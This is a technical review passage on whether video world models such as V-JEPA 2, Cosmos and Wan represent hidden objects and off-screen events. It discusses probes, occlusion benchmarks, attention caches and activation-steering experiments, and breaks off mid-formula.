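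The encoder processes the whole window at once, so a token on the closed box can draw on frames from before the box closed. This is therefore not quite memory, and Xie and Alanwar point out that these results don't show information surviving from one window to the next. They also give no exit-control score for this probe, and it may partly respond to a ball having been in the scene at all.

They then fitted a probe on the encoder's references for the open box, with and without a ball, and applied it unchanged to the predictor's output. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. They conclude from this that the failure is in the predictor.

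The 0.91 and 2% figures are less directly comparable than they look, because they come from different probes. The first probe can use any sign that a closed box contains a ball, whereas the second tests for the pattern with which the encoder represents a visible ball. When Xie and Alanwar fitted a new probe to the predictor's output, it distinguished boxes with a ball from both controls with an accuracy of at least 0.99 at every delay. By that standard, the ball is decodable from the predictor's output as well, but the output lacks the ball in the form that anyone comparing it with real video would look for.

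V-JEPA 2 renders no frames, so the predictor's output is its closest equivalent to a predicted frame. The new probe's success makes this one of the closest known cases to a model that encodes a fact missing from its prediction. But in the exit control, the ball is last visible at the edge of the frame, not at the box. A probe could therefore separate the two conditions using any trace of where the ball was last seen, even if the output contained nothing about the inside of the box.

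### Why "lost" describes a decision

When the share of "present" decisions for the moving ball fell from 0.92 to 0.00, the average signed distance fell only from +0.014 to −0.030. In the control, where no ball was ever drawn, the average was −0.094 at the same moment. The two averages still differed at every step to the end of the window, so some trace of the ball remained after the decision had changed.

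The signed distance also makes the trace look smaller than it is. Errors that have nothing to do with the ball add to both distances and pull e towards 0. Even the copy of the last view scores only +0.105 at the first step, although it leads to the right decision in 98% of scenes. Xie and Alanwar therefore also calculated how far along the line from one world to the other the prediction lies:

α = (ẑ − z_absent) · (z_present − z_absent) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²,

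with all vectors averaged over the region. Here 0 is the empty world and 1 the world with the ball, and errors at right angles to the line don't count. In the earlier example, if 0.60 and 0.63 were straight-line distances, α would be 0.48, almost halfway.

The value for the moving ball at 0.27 seconds was also 0.48, compared with 0.14 for the control. It fell slowly, to 0.43 at half a second and 0.33 at 2.9 seconds. At half a second, the prediction was 0.29 above the control and the copy of the last view was 0.73 above it, so the predictor retained about 40% of what a frozen picture would have. Across all conditions for the Huge version, this proportion ranged from 14% to 60%, and it was lowest for a ball that had been in a box for nearly three seconds. For a moving ball, the exit control scored about the same as no ball, so the trace depends on where the ball should be.

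The training loss is another reason not to equate "absent" with a complete loss of information. V-JEPA models minimise absolute differences, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OccJEPA* that the best prediction under such a loss is the median of what might be there. If an ideal predictor assigned a 45% chance to the ball being in the band, the median would be plain background. V-JEPA 2 doesn't follow this rule exactly, since its actual outputs lie between the two worlds, but an "absent" decision could still come from a model that assigns the ball a somewhat less than even chance of being there. Settling how the decision relates to such a probability would require running the test on a predictor whose correct probabilities are known. Xie and Alanwar lead with the decision because it reflects what a user of the predictor's output would get.

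### Hiding 90% of the picture

The predictor might have failed because V-JEPA 2 did not train on gaps like the one in the main test. Its training masks hide the same regions in every frame and cover about 90% of the clip, whereas the test removes one band partway through and leaves the rest visible.

Xie and Alanwar first changed the shape of the gap by hiding a block in every frame and letting the ball approach it in full view for 2.1 seconds. One step after the ball entered the block, the share of "present" decisions was 0.52 for the Huge version, 0.33 for Giant and 0.08 for Large. After that, it was at most 0.30 for all three.

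They then hid a random 90% of the remaining picture, leaving only the ball's approach intact. The Huge version now kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, with shares of at least 0.87, while the control was at 0.02 after the first step. The other two versions still lost it within 0.3 seconds. A likely explanation is that the Huge predictor can track a hidden ball from its earlier path, but usually fills the gap from the surrounding background instead and uses the path only when that background isn't available.

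Further experiments don't support blaming training masks that hide a region in every frame, even though these masks let the predictor fill gaps using what is visible at the same instant. Predictors that the researchers trained on synthetic scenes with only such masks kept a moving ball for 1.6 seconds. The researchers also gave the Large version another 16,000 training steps on real video with the same kind of mask, after which it kept a moving ball for 1.1–1.6 seconds. Their training differed from Meta's in clip length, masking ratio and other respects, and they did not test which of these differences mattered. When they added masks that begin partway through a clip, the model tended to leave a moving ball where it was last seen.

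No version of the test hides the entire picture from some moment on, as a forecasting test would. Xie and Alanwar also did not test the separate predictor that Meta trained for planning, which takes a robot's actions as input. All their curves come from one renderer, with a single row, a single speed and rigid boxes. They had no comparable pairs of real videos in which something passes behind an obstacle.

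Zhang, Jiang and colleagues provide a partial check with more realistic footage and a newer model, V-JEPA 2.1. To outline whole objects in video, including the parts hidden behind other things, their method removes every token outside the visible part of an object and has the predictor fill in the rest. In footage from a game engine, the released predictor's output was closer to the object's visible parts than to the background for only 11.4% of the hidden tokens. Fine-tuning raised that share to 66.5%, but the same network trained from random weights reached only 6.6%.

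The released predictor thus barely completes hidden objects, but its weights are a good starting point for learning to do so. Zhang and colleagues note a mismatch between pretraining and this task that may explain the poor completion. In pretraining, the correct answer for a missing region is whatever the camera shows there, so where a car hides a pedestrian's legs, the correct answer is the car. Unlike a ball in a box, the objects in their test usually remain partly in view, so the test measures shape completion more than memory.

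### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Xie and Alanwar adapted their test to two models that work differently. VideoMAE reconstructs missing pixels, so they compared its reconstruction with the pixels of each world. At first, the test gave "present" in 73–100% of control scenes with no visible ball over the first six steps. VideoMAE's training target rescales the contrast within each patch, and a ball of uniform colour has no contrast to rescale, so a featureless reconstruction counted as a match. Using a chequered ball removed this artefact. The large model then kept the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the base models did not keep it at all.

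The 4-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict1 assigns a probability to each successive video code. For the moment when the box opens, the researchers compared the log-probability of the codes showing a ball with that of the codes showing an empty box. Balls are harder to predict than boxes in any case, so they subtracted the same difference for a control:

memory = [log p(ball) − log p(empty)] in the main scene − [log p(ball) − log p(empty)] in the control.

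The table gives the average over 30 scenes in nats (natural-log units). A positive number means the model assigns the ball a higher probability than it does in the control.

| Box | Time hidden | Against a box that never held a ball | Against a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stays put | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moves | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
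| Moves | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

With only the first control, Cosmos would appear to retain information about the ball in both kinds of box. The exit control shows that for the moving box, it only predicts that there is a ball somewhere. Xie and Alanwar have no explanation for the negative values.

The result for the stationary box is good evidence of memory, because Cosmos can't use later frames. But the test measured Cosmos's probabilities for the next codes rather than its activations, so a linear probe on its layers might still find the ball in the moving box. The clips were also smaller than those Cosmos had trained on.

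### Training a model to expect the ball

V-JEPA 2's predictor can learn about containers quickly. Xie and Alanwar trained it for 3,000 steps, with the encoder unchanged, on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of "present" decisions for a ball in a box rose from at most 0.17 to 1.00 at every delay, and the share in both controls stayed at or below 0.02.

A perfect score is not surprising, since the training scenes came from the same renderer as the test. The only test outside that setting used backgrounds from real video, and there the share was 0.85–0.97. The predictor also often failed to revise its prediction when shown that it was wrong. In the earlier test with a missing band, the researchers showed it at the end that the band was empty, and it still predicted the ball in 65–100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. A predictor trained on natural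 video with masks that begin partway through did revise its prediction in this situation.

The same training raised accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3% for the Huge version, from 61.4% to 64.4% for Large and from 54.2% to 75.0% for Giant. To test whether the gain came from the new expectation about boxes, Xie and Alanwar trained the Huge predictor on three variants without the container task: one with moving objects, one where nothing moves, and one where every object jumps to a random position in each frame. They scored IntPhys under two rules, one using two frames of context and the other using the lowest forecast error across several context lengths.

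| Training of the predictor | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released) | 0.03 | at most 0.17 | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Container scenes | – | 1.00 | 93.3% | 91.4% |
| Moving objects, no container task | 0.88 | at most 0.30 | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Nothing moves | 0.18 | at most 0.30 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Objects jump at random | 0.58 | at most 0.30 | 88.7% | 91.0% |

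The predictor that learned the container task does no better on IntPhys than the one trained on moving objects without it. Under the two-frame rule, the predictor that never saw motion in training does about as well as the one that did, although it loses track of a moving ball much sooner. Of the 10.1-point gain, 4.5 points appear even when the training objects jump around at random. This part can't come from learning that objects persist, and probably comes from adapting to rendered scenes.

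The contrast is sharpest for a Large model trained on real video with a mixture of masks and some container scenes. It scored 1.00 for keeping a ball in a box, while its IntPhys accuracy fell from 61.4% to 53.1% under the two-frame rule. Its accuracy rose under the second rule, which makes the benchmark even harder to interpret. The researchers' implementation of the second rule also gives the released model a much lower score than published results do, so the last column is only useful for comparing their own models.

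Real hands were a harder test than boxes. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to film of an open palm that then closed. A probe on the encoder detected the coin with an accuracy of 0.75–0.89 while the palm was open, but only 0.56–0.59 once it had closed, so here the encoder itself lost the object. A predictor trained on hands with and without a coin learned a shortcut and also predicted a coin when it had disappeared before the hand closed. The researchers removed the shortcut by adding such cases to the training data and training the encoder too. The resulting model separated all the cases correctly on eight new events, only three of which included a removed coin, but its IntPhys accuracy fell to about 30%, well below chance.

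If information reaches the encoder but the predictor doesn't use it, another remedy is to give the predictor better access to earlier frames. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a small trainable memory to V-JEPA 2 Giant without changing the original weights. The memory stores tokens from early, middle and recent frames, and a few extra tokens retrieve them while the predictor runs. Accuracy on the 506 pairs of IntPhys 2 rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, a gain of nine pairs, which is too few to show that the memory helps. Gains were larger in some subgroups, but the researchers chose the best context length for each one separately. The largest gain, from 46% to 63%, was for changes to an object's appearance under a fixed camera, a subgroup of only about 52 pairs.

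Training can also target the generated video directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, wrote 150 programs that animate scenes of hiding, containment and solid barriers, and rendered 10,000 clips with each. In one scene, a ball is under one of three identical cups on a turntable. The turntable rotates half a turn, and then the right cup lifts. They fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Cosmos 3 family to generate the second half of each clip from the first.

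Twenty people then compared videos from this model and 13 others without knowing which model had made each video. The fine-tuned model came third overall and first among the four that continue a clip from its last frame. Its lead over the second-placed model of those four corresponds to winning about 78% of direct comparisons. It did best on scenes in which a group of motionless objects is covered and then uncovered, and worst on collisions. In the turntable scene, the commercial model Seedance 2.5 rotated the cups correctly but then revealed the ball at its old position, under the wrong cup. This resembles Cosmos-Predict1's failure with the moving box, though it is a single example.

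The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the researchers left out the Cosmos model they started from. The test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, and raters judged permanence together with naturalness and agreement with the prompt. Nobody has yet probed the fine-tuned model's activations, so it is unknown whether the model keeps a more usable record of the hidden ball or has learned how such clips usually end.

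### Models that receive object positions

A model that learns from video has to find objects before it can remember them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, removed the need to find objects by giving small models lists of their positions and velocities. They trained a recurrent network, a small transformer and a state-space model to observe eight time steps and predict the next eight. They used 900 sequences, split equally among free motion, collisions and occlusions.

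A linear readout of the models' hidden states gave scores for three kinds of structure: ordinary motion, contact and object permanence. The permanence score rose when an object became hidden, but this could mean only that the hidden state encodes the type of event, which a separate probe could identify perfectly. Liu and Chen therefore removed the component of the hidden state along the permanence direction and measured how much this increased the error in predicted positions while the object was hidden.

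Removing the permanence direction raised the error by 0.0071 on average, and the error rose for every architecture and training run. But removing a random direction of matched size raised it by about 0.0084. For collisions, removing the contact direction raised the error by 0.0032, compared with about 0.0014 for a random direction. The models therefore seem to rely specifically on the contact direction, but the experiment gives no such evidence for the permanence direction. With nothing removed, the average error over all test sequences was between 0.0001 and 0.00025, so removing even a random direction greatly increases the error, which may hide a more specific effect.

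Liu and Chen conclude that the models are sensitive to changes along the permanence direction, but also to changes along other directions. Without the random control, the data would have seemed to prove that the models use a representation of hidden objects.

### No such probe for diffusion models

No published study appears to have probed a video diffusion model for the position or identity of an object behind a screen. Xie and Alanwar say they left out diffusion models. Kneifl and colleagues used clips with no obstacles that could hide a ball. The work on diffusion models that Ghorbani reviews covers depth, physical quantities and plausibility, but not hidden objects. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (Yin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, since it probes Wan and CogVideoX for objects that the camera has turned away from.

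The red dots of Shrivastava and colleagues also don't show where the generator places an object while it is hidden, even though they often reappear on the right object after an occlusion. While no red is visible, the tracking program only holds the dot's last position and widens its search.

The closed-box test could work on a generator with only small changes. One clip would show a ball rolling behind a box and another would show a ball leaving the frame, and both would end before the ball could reappear. Once the ball is out of sight, the box and its surroundings look the same in both clips. If the autoencoder had not already mixed information from earlier frames into the box's tokens at the end of the clip, a probe on those tokens could distinguish the clips only if the transformer had brought that information in.

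## Testing whether events continue off screen

The tests with boxes and missing regions hide a ball for at most a few seconds, during which it only moves or stays put. In a longer simulation, most of the scene is off screen at any moment, and events there should continue. For example, a candle should keep burning while the camera points elsewhere. Several benchmarks from 2026 have models generate videos in which the view returns to an unfinished event. They score only the generated frames, so they also work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't record.

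### Turning the camera away and back

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, ran a test called WRBench on 23 video generators. In one scene, a cat stands on a bedroom floor, and the prompt describes it jumping onto the bed while the camera turns away and back. If the event continues off screen, the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. WRBench has 25 families of scenes, each with four kinds of event. The kinds differ in whether an object moves elsewhere and whether it changes in place, for example by folding or tipping over. The models produced 9,600 videos.

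A wrong ending can have trivial causes, such as a camera that never turned. Lu and colleagues therefore score several stages separately: the camera's path, the quality of the picture, the event while it is visible, whether the target leaves and returns in recognisable form, and its position and state on return. For the event and the return, a vision-language model, which takes a video and answers questions about it, acts as the judge. Its probability of answering "yes" to a question is

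p = exp(L_yes) / (exp(L_yes) + exp(L_no)),

where L_yes and L_no are its log-scores for the two answers. Questions about things that should not appear count as 1 − p, and the score is the average over all questions. A score of 0.64 therefore means that the judge gave the desired answers an average probability of 64%, not that 64% of the returns were correct.

A second vision-language model checks whether a return is clear enough to judge. Only 2,073 videos, about 22%, passed. The table shows six of the models.

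| Model | What guides the new view | Videos with a judgeable return | State while visible | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 3D points from a source video | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World | Source video | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| LiveWorld | Camera controls | 39.6% | 0.541 | 0.600 |
| HyDRA | Source video | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1 (14B) | Camera controls | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
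| Hailuo 2.3 | Prompt only | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |

Models that receive footage of the scene, or geometry derived from it, usually bring the target back most often, while models that receive only a prompt mostly keep it in the frame. But Gen3C, which returns the target four times as often as Wan-Fun, scores about the same on the target's state. Size doesn't help either. The state score fell from 0.657 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan-Fun 2.1 to 0.621 for the 14-billion version, although these figures come from only about 70 and 90 videos. Events that change an object in place are the hardest. They lowered the state score on return by 0.068 on average, while events that moved the object elsewhere raised it by 0.038.

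Lu and colleagues' main conclusion is that when the camera returns to a target, the target resumes in the state it had when the camera left. In their examples, a cup that should have been knocked over is still upright, and a person who should have sat down is still standing.

The scores support this less directly than the examples do, because they don't distinguish a frozen target from one that returns wrong in some other way. The examples also include a blanket with the wrong folds and a person who dissolves while out of view. For 14 of the 23 models, the state score is higher on return than while the target is visible. The averages therefore show no general drop off screen, but the two scores cover different videos, so the higher scores on return don't mean that leaving the view helps. Events with neither a move nor an in-place change score 0.618 on return, about the same as the 0.603 for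 events with both. Much of the shortfall from a perfect score may therefore reflect the judge's uncertainty or general faults in the videos.

### Comparing hidden and visible processes

STEVO-Bench, from *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026), has 225 tasks in which a process begins, such as water filling a glass, before something interrupts the view. The prompt specifies that a curtain or piece of cardboard covers the camera's view, or that the light goes off. Models with camera controls turn the camera away instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro first checks that the process started and that the view was fully blocked. It then judges whether the process progressed, whether it obeyed physics and whether the scene stayed coherent. Success requires all three.

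Veo 3 succeeded in 8.7% of cases and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro in 8.1%, while no other model exceeded 0.9%. The models failed mainly because the hidden process did not advance. Veo 3's videos were physically plausible 82.6% of the time, but the hidden process advanced in only 17.4%. When Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generated processes in full view, their average rate of progress was 84.6%.

These two models can therefore draw the processes but usually don't continue them out of sight. Part of the drop may come from the harder prompt, which asks for a curtain to come and go as well as for the process. A test with a curtain that never covers the process would measure how much of the drop comes from the prompt.

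Models with camera controls did even worse, with events progressing in at most 3.4% of cases. They tended to freeze the scene as the camera turned, and when an event did continue, they often failed to follow the camera instructions. Ma and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which include many rendered videos of a camera moving through a static scene.

In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared generated videos with a record of what should have happened. They collected 360 clips, 196 from a game engine and 164 filmed indoors, in which the camera leaves a changing object and later returns to it. Ten models generated videos from each clip's first frame. A segmentation program searched for the object in every frame after its expected return. The score is the program's average confidence across those frames, counting frames where it found nothing as 0.

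The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.582. LTX-Video scored 0.330, higher than several models with camera controls, because it barely moved the camera and the object never left the picture. The score measures only whether a recognisable object is present, so a candle that stopped burning off screen can score as well as one that burned down correctly. To detect frozen events, MemoBench relies on comparisons with the true frames and on questions to Gemini.

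### What a judge can verify

In *World Observer*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026) argue that a vision-language judge rates whether an object looks natural when it comes back into view, but can't verify where the object should be. Since both the camera and the object move, checking the position requires reconstructing the motion in three dimensions. In one of their examples, the judge rated an object's motion as consistent although the object had stopped while out of view. In another, it accepted a car whose path no longer followed its earlier motion.

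Two examples don't establish an error rate, and the objection applies more to positions than to outcomes, since deciding whether a cat is on the bed requires little geometry. In WRBench, the judge and human annotators preferred opposite videos in only 8 of 136 comparisons of state on return. But the annotators also see only the frames, so their agreement with the judge can't show that either is right about a position. Even progress is hard to judge by eye. In STEVO-Bench, the automatic judge agreed with annotators on progress at a balanced accuracy of 0.64, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.62, where chance is 0.5.

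Choi and colleagues instead estimate each object's position in space from a segmentation mask and a depth network. They take its displacement d between the last frame before it leaves and the first after it returns, and compare this with a reference displacement r:

score = max(0, d · r / max(‖d‖, ‖r‖)²).

The reference comes from either the true video or the object's motion before it left the frame. If a car should have travelled eight metres but reappears only two metres along the same line, it scores 2 × 8 / 64 = 0.25. A frozen car scores 0. This method measures position directly, but it is subject to the depth network's errors and doesn't detect changes such as a match burning down.

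The test clips are 77 frames long, short enough for a model to generate in one pass with every earlier frame available. Limited memory therefore can't explain why existing models still lost objects, froze them or brought them back with the wrong motion.

### What a wrong return can mean

Suppose a ball is rolling to the right when the camera turns away, and is at its last visible position when the camera returns. Three different failures could produce this same video. The model may have kept the ball's last visible position and never updated it. It may have lost the position and drawn a ball where the rest of the scene made one likely. Or its activations may have held the correct new position while the rendered frames followed something else, such as a stored view of the old scene.

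Probes could help explain why a ball reappears in the wrong place after the camera looks away and returns. Researchers could train one probe to decode the ball's last visible position and another to decode its correct current position, then apply both to activations from while the camera is away and when it returns. If only the old position is decodable, the model probably never updated the ball's position. If neither is decodable, the model has probably lost the position, although a linear probe can also fail because the model stores the position in another form. If the new position is decodable but the ball appears at the old one, the error is in the rendering.

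The moment of return matters because a model could calculate a hidden object's new position only when the camera comes back, instead of updating it continuously. The small models discussed later show why prediction may not require a full state. In a diffusion transformer like Wan, tokens in the returning view can attend directly to frames from before the camera turned away, so the frames in between don't have to contain any information about the ball.

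A correct scene when the camera returns is also ambiguous. If the prompt says that a cat jumps onto the bed, a model can draw the cat there without having tracked the jump. Choi and colleagues' prompts also describe the off-screen motion. A stricter test would keep the prompt and the last visible frame the same but vary a ball's speed and how long the camera points away. A model guessing from the prompt would then place the ball correctly only by chance.

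### Where the state could be kept

Many interactive world models generate video in short chunks. When a chunk is finished, each attention layer saves every token's key and value in the attention cache. The value is the information passed to later tokens. The cache for a one-minute video from the 14-billion-parameter LingBot-World-Fast takes up over 200 gigabytes, so many systems keep only a sliding window of recent chunks.

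Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WorldKV*, tested what a model can recover from the full cache. They used 60 camera paths that return to an earlier viewpoint and compared the new frames with those from the first visit using PSNR, a measure of pixel similarity (higher is better). LingBot-World-Fast scored 15.9 with the full cache and 12.2 with a sliding window. Matrix-Game-2.0 was trained only on short clips, with a window of six latent frames, but the full cache still raised its score from 11.4 to 13.7. When the camera turned back, attention in both models shifted to the cached chunks that showed the same view.

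Cached entries don't change once written, so those from before the camera turned away record the past. Yi and colleagues' test rewards reproducing that past state, since a candle that had correctly burned down would match the first visit less well. If the cache also contains the candle's updated state, it must be in entries added while the camera is away, for example at tokens that depict a bare wall. Those tokens can attend to earlier chunks and could store what they compute about the candle.

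A probe would have to read these newer entries and predict the object's current state. It could not target the tokens around the object, because an object outside the picture has none, unlike the rolling balls that Kneifl and colleagues probed. Running the same probe on the older entries would give a baseline. For a ball at steady speed, the current position is x + vt, where x is the last visible position, v the speed and t the time since then. If t varies between clips, a linear probe can't calculate the product vt from x and v alone. If the probe succeeded on the newer entries and failed on the older ones, that would be good evidence that the network had advanced the ball's position.

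Some models have an additional memory, which usually also records the past. VMem retrieves earlier views, and in tests by Ma and colleagues it reproduced the first frame quite accurately but did not advance the event. Gen3C stores the scene as points in space, which helps it bring objects back but does not record changes that happen off screen. When objects came back into view, its state score was 0.711 for those that had moved and 0.559 for those that had changed in place. Researchers can inspect stored points or frames directly, so they need a probe only where the memory consists of learned vectors. Unlike these models, LiveWorld simulates hidden objects forward in time, so a probe would have to check whether the simulated state matches the correct current one.

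An explicit trajectory stores an object's current position outside the network. *WorldCraft* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a user click on an object and draw a path for it. The system anchors the path to the first camera position and projects it into every later view, so the object's assigned position keeps changing while it is out of sight. However, the attention cache still contains the old position, which conflicts with the assigned one when the object returns. Gu and colleagues blocked access to cached frames from just before the object left if they showed nearly the same view as the returning camera. In 50 videos with the object out of sight for four chunks, this reduced the position error on return by 27%, evidently because those frames had been biasing the object toward its old position.

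A probe could test whether the activations at the moment of return encode the assigned position, which the user supplied, or the cached one. Because both positions are known and they differ, this is a good setting for detecting a model that encodes the right position but renders the wrong one.

World Observer generates a low-resolution panorama of the surroundings alongside the main view, so a person can follow events outside the main view. The two views exchange information through attention. In simulated street scenes, removing the panorama lowered the score for agreement with the true motion from 0.531 to 0.387, although more objects left and returned as they should. When the two views disagree, a probe would still be useful for checking whether the main view's activations contain the position shown in the panorama.

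## Changing the activations and watching what the model does

A probe might recover a ball's correct position from the activations while the rendered frames show the ball somewhere else. That result would not show whether the model uses the position. A network can compute a property as a by-product and not use it in later layers. Suppose the later layers use an activation h only after multiplying it by a matrix A, and the property shifts h along a direction v for which Av = 0. A probe on h could then recover the property perfectly, even though that shift has no effect on the model's output.

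To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change the activations during a run and compare the result with an unchanged run. A convincing intervention meets three requirements:

- The intended change occurs. After a push towards "rolling right", the ball should roll right, not just differently.
- Control pushes of the same size, for example along random directions, don't have this effect.
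- The rest of the output stays mostly intact, because a push that wrecks the video will also change the ball's path.

The result also has to come from something other than the probe that supplied the direction. Pushing h a distance α along a probe's own weights w gives

w · (h + α w/‖w‖) + b = (w · h + b) + α‖w‖,

so the probe's reading rises by α‖w‖ whatever the network does. The same would happen with a probe fitted on random labels.

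Chen and colleagues came close to meeting these requirements in image generation when they moved objects to places chosen in advance, but the evidence for video is weaker.

### Making a ball roll right

Kneifl and colleagues tried to reverse the direction of a rolling ball. Their prompt described a purple ball at rest on a wooden floor, seen from above, that starts to roll and leaves through "the left or right edge". The edge depends on the seed, the random noise from which generation starts. They used 52 seeds for which the ball rolled left and changed the activations to try to make it roll right.

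The direction of the push came from a probe fitted on noised simulator clips. This probe did not average over tokens but had a separate weight vector d_s for each token position s. During generation, they turned each token's activation h_s part of the way towards d_s:

h_s ← [sin((1 − α)θ) h_s + sin(αθ) d_s] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors and α is the fraction of the turn, 0.275 for Wan and 0.25 for the other two models. Unrelated vectors with thousands of components are nearly at right angles. In that case, α = 0.25 keeps 92% of the original vector and adds 38% of the target, which is a large change. They applied it after a single block and only in the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, when the latent is still almost all noise.

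A segmentation program tracked the ball in the finished video and labeled its motion left, right or unclassified. Motion was unclassified if the ball's path was vertical or ambiguous, the ball fell apart, or extra objects appeared.

| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block changed | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| Push to the right: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt says "right edge", no push: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
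| Push to the left: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push to the left: ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The program measured the intended change in the frames, not with a probe, and the change occurred in a third to almost half of the videos. The result also shows that a direction fitted on noised simulator clips can affect a model while it generates its own video. This was uncertain because the model never passes through the states recorded from those clips.

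The prompt shows how easily ordinary text conditioning changes the ball's direction. The push did far better in CogVideoX and Open-Sora. In Wan, the difference amounts to about eight seeds and could be chance. (Three of the rates, including the 1.7%, don't match any whole number out of 52, so some runs may have used a different number of seeds.)

The leftward push is a useful control, but it doesn't replace a push in a random direction. The prompt doesn't specify which way the ball rolls, so a disturbance that merely re-randomized the direction could send up to half of the balls to the right, if both directions are equally common. All three flip rates are low enough for this to explain them. If the pushes had only this effect, the leftward push should have flipped some balls too. It flipped none, but that could be because it reinforced the direction in which they were already rolling. Kneifl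 and colleagues report no pushes along random directions and no attempt to turn right-rolling balls to the left. Either test would help show whether the pushes do more than re-randomize the direction.

The last row of the table measures the damage done by the push. A push to the left should not change the motion of a ball already rolling left, but in Open-Sora only a third of these balls still counted as rolling left. None counted as rolling right, so the other two thirds were unclassified. In Wan, 23% were unclassified. The push therefore often spoils the motion, and the third requirement is met only partly in Wan and hardly at all in Open-Sora.

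It's also unclear what the push changes inside the model. In the simulator clips, the ball starts near the centre, so a ball that rolls right is over tokens on the right late in the clip. A probe with separate weights for every token can learn this pattern. Pushing along its weights might then insert traces of a ball at those places instead of changing a stored direction of motion, and either would change the generated video.

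### Why speed and gravity have resisted steering

Most of the high scores for speed, gravity and momentum come from probes that average over tokens, so each probe gives only one vector to add to the activations. Kneifl and colleagues added a single vector to every token but could not steer even the direction in which the ball rolled. Small changes had no clear effect, and larger ones ruined the video without turning the ball.

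The proposed explanation is that the ball covers only a few tokens, so in a direction with one vector per token, a few vectors are large and most are close to zero. Averaging them keeps only about 3% of the signal, measured by squared length. Pushing harder to compensate mostly shifts the background, which never carried the signal, and the picture smears or pans sideways.

Keeping one vector per token avoids this problem, but the probe then needs a weight for every component of every token, which is too many to fit with a few hundred clips. This approach worked for left versus right, the simplest target, but not for the other quantities. Changing only the tokens around the ball might help, but the ball's position isn't known in advance during generation, and at high noise it may not yet be determined within the model either.

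The gravity probe reached an R² of 0.92 in Wan, but no intervention has shown whether the model uses its estimate of gravity when it draws a falling ball.

### Pushes that only a probe registers

The V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoders don't render frames that could show the effect of changing their activations. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports steering the physical expectations of VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer encoder. A linear probe at layer 5 classified IntPhys clips as possible or impossible with 70.1% accuracy. Adding the probe's weight vector to every token at that layer raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.

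The probability comes from the same layer-5 probe, so the change follows from the arithmetic above. The reported flip rates, 25% for a push towards "impossible" and 75% for a push the other way, follow from it too. Before the push, the probe classified about 75% of the test clips as impossible, so only the remaining 25% could flip to "impossible", while 75% could flip the other way.

Alam also found that adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and concluded that the relevant representation is at layer 5 or earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which is computed before those layers, so changing them could not have affected its output. Adding the vector at layers 0 to 4 did flip the probe's output, which was not guaranteed. This shows that some of the added vector persists for up to five more layers, but without a random direction for comparison, it is hard to say whether that is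 unusual.

Alam used a random vector only to measure its angle to the probe's weights, which was 85°, and takes the difference from 90° as a sign that the probe's direction has meaning. In 768 dimensions, random vectors typically miss a right angle by about 2°, so 85° is somewhat unusual, but the angle to a random vector can't show that the probe's direction has meaning. None of the three requirements is met. A better test, which Alam proposes as future work, would push the activations at layer 5 and look at the pixels that VideoMAE's own decoder reconstructs.

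Joseph and colleagues were more careful to avoid this circularity when they steered the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2 Large. At layer 8, they fitted a probe for the sine and cosine of the angle, removed the two dimensions it used, fitted another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. To steer a clip, they solved for the activation at which all the chosen probes would give the target angle, leaving everything outside the probes' dimensions unchanged. They then measured the result with a separate probe fitted on other clips.

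The steering target was 90° for clips moving in eight directions. Without steering, the separate probe's reading was off by 82.9° on average. Steering with one to five probes left an error above 50°, and steering with 20 probes, or about 40 dimensions, reduced it to 11.9°. Direction is evidently encoded redundantly. If dozens of dimensions carry it, the rest still encode the old direction after two are changed, and a new probe will mostly read that.

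This is good evidence about how the layer stores direction, but not about whether the model uses it. The separate probe reads the same layer that the researchers changed, so no later computation is involved. One could test whether the model uses direction by passing the steered activations through the rest of the encoder and into V-JEPA 2's predictor, then checking whether the predicted ball moves in the new direction. Joseph and colleagues also don't report whether steering direction changed other properties, such as speed.

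Their result also matters for failed interventions, because if pushing the activations along one direction has no effect, the model may still use the property through the other copies.

### Measuring the size of a change

Zhang pushed the activations at layer 5 of IRIS's transformer along the probes' directions for the ball and the paddle in Breakout, then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next picture codes changed. The measure was KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The divergence rose with the size of the push, with a correlation of about 0.97 for each of the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

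Almost any direction would pass this test. For a small push α, the divergence grows roughly as

KL ≈ c α²,

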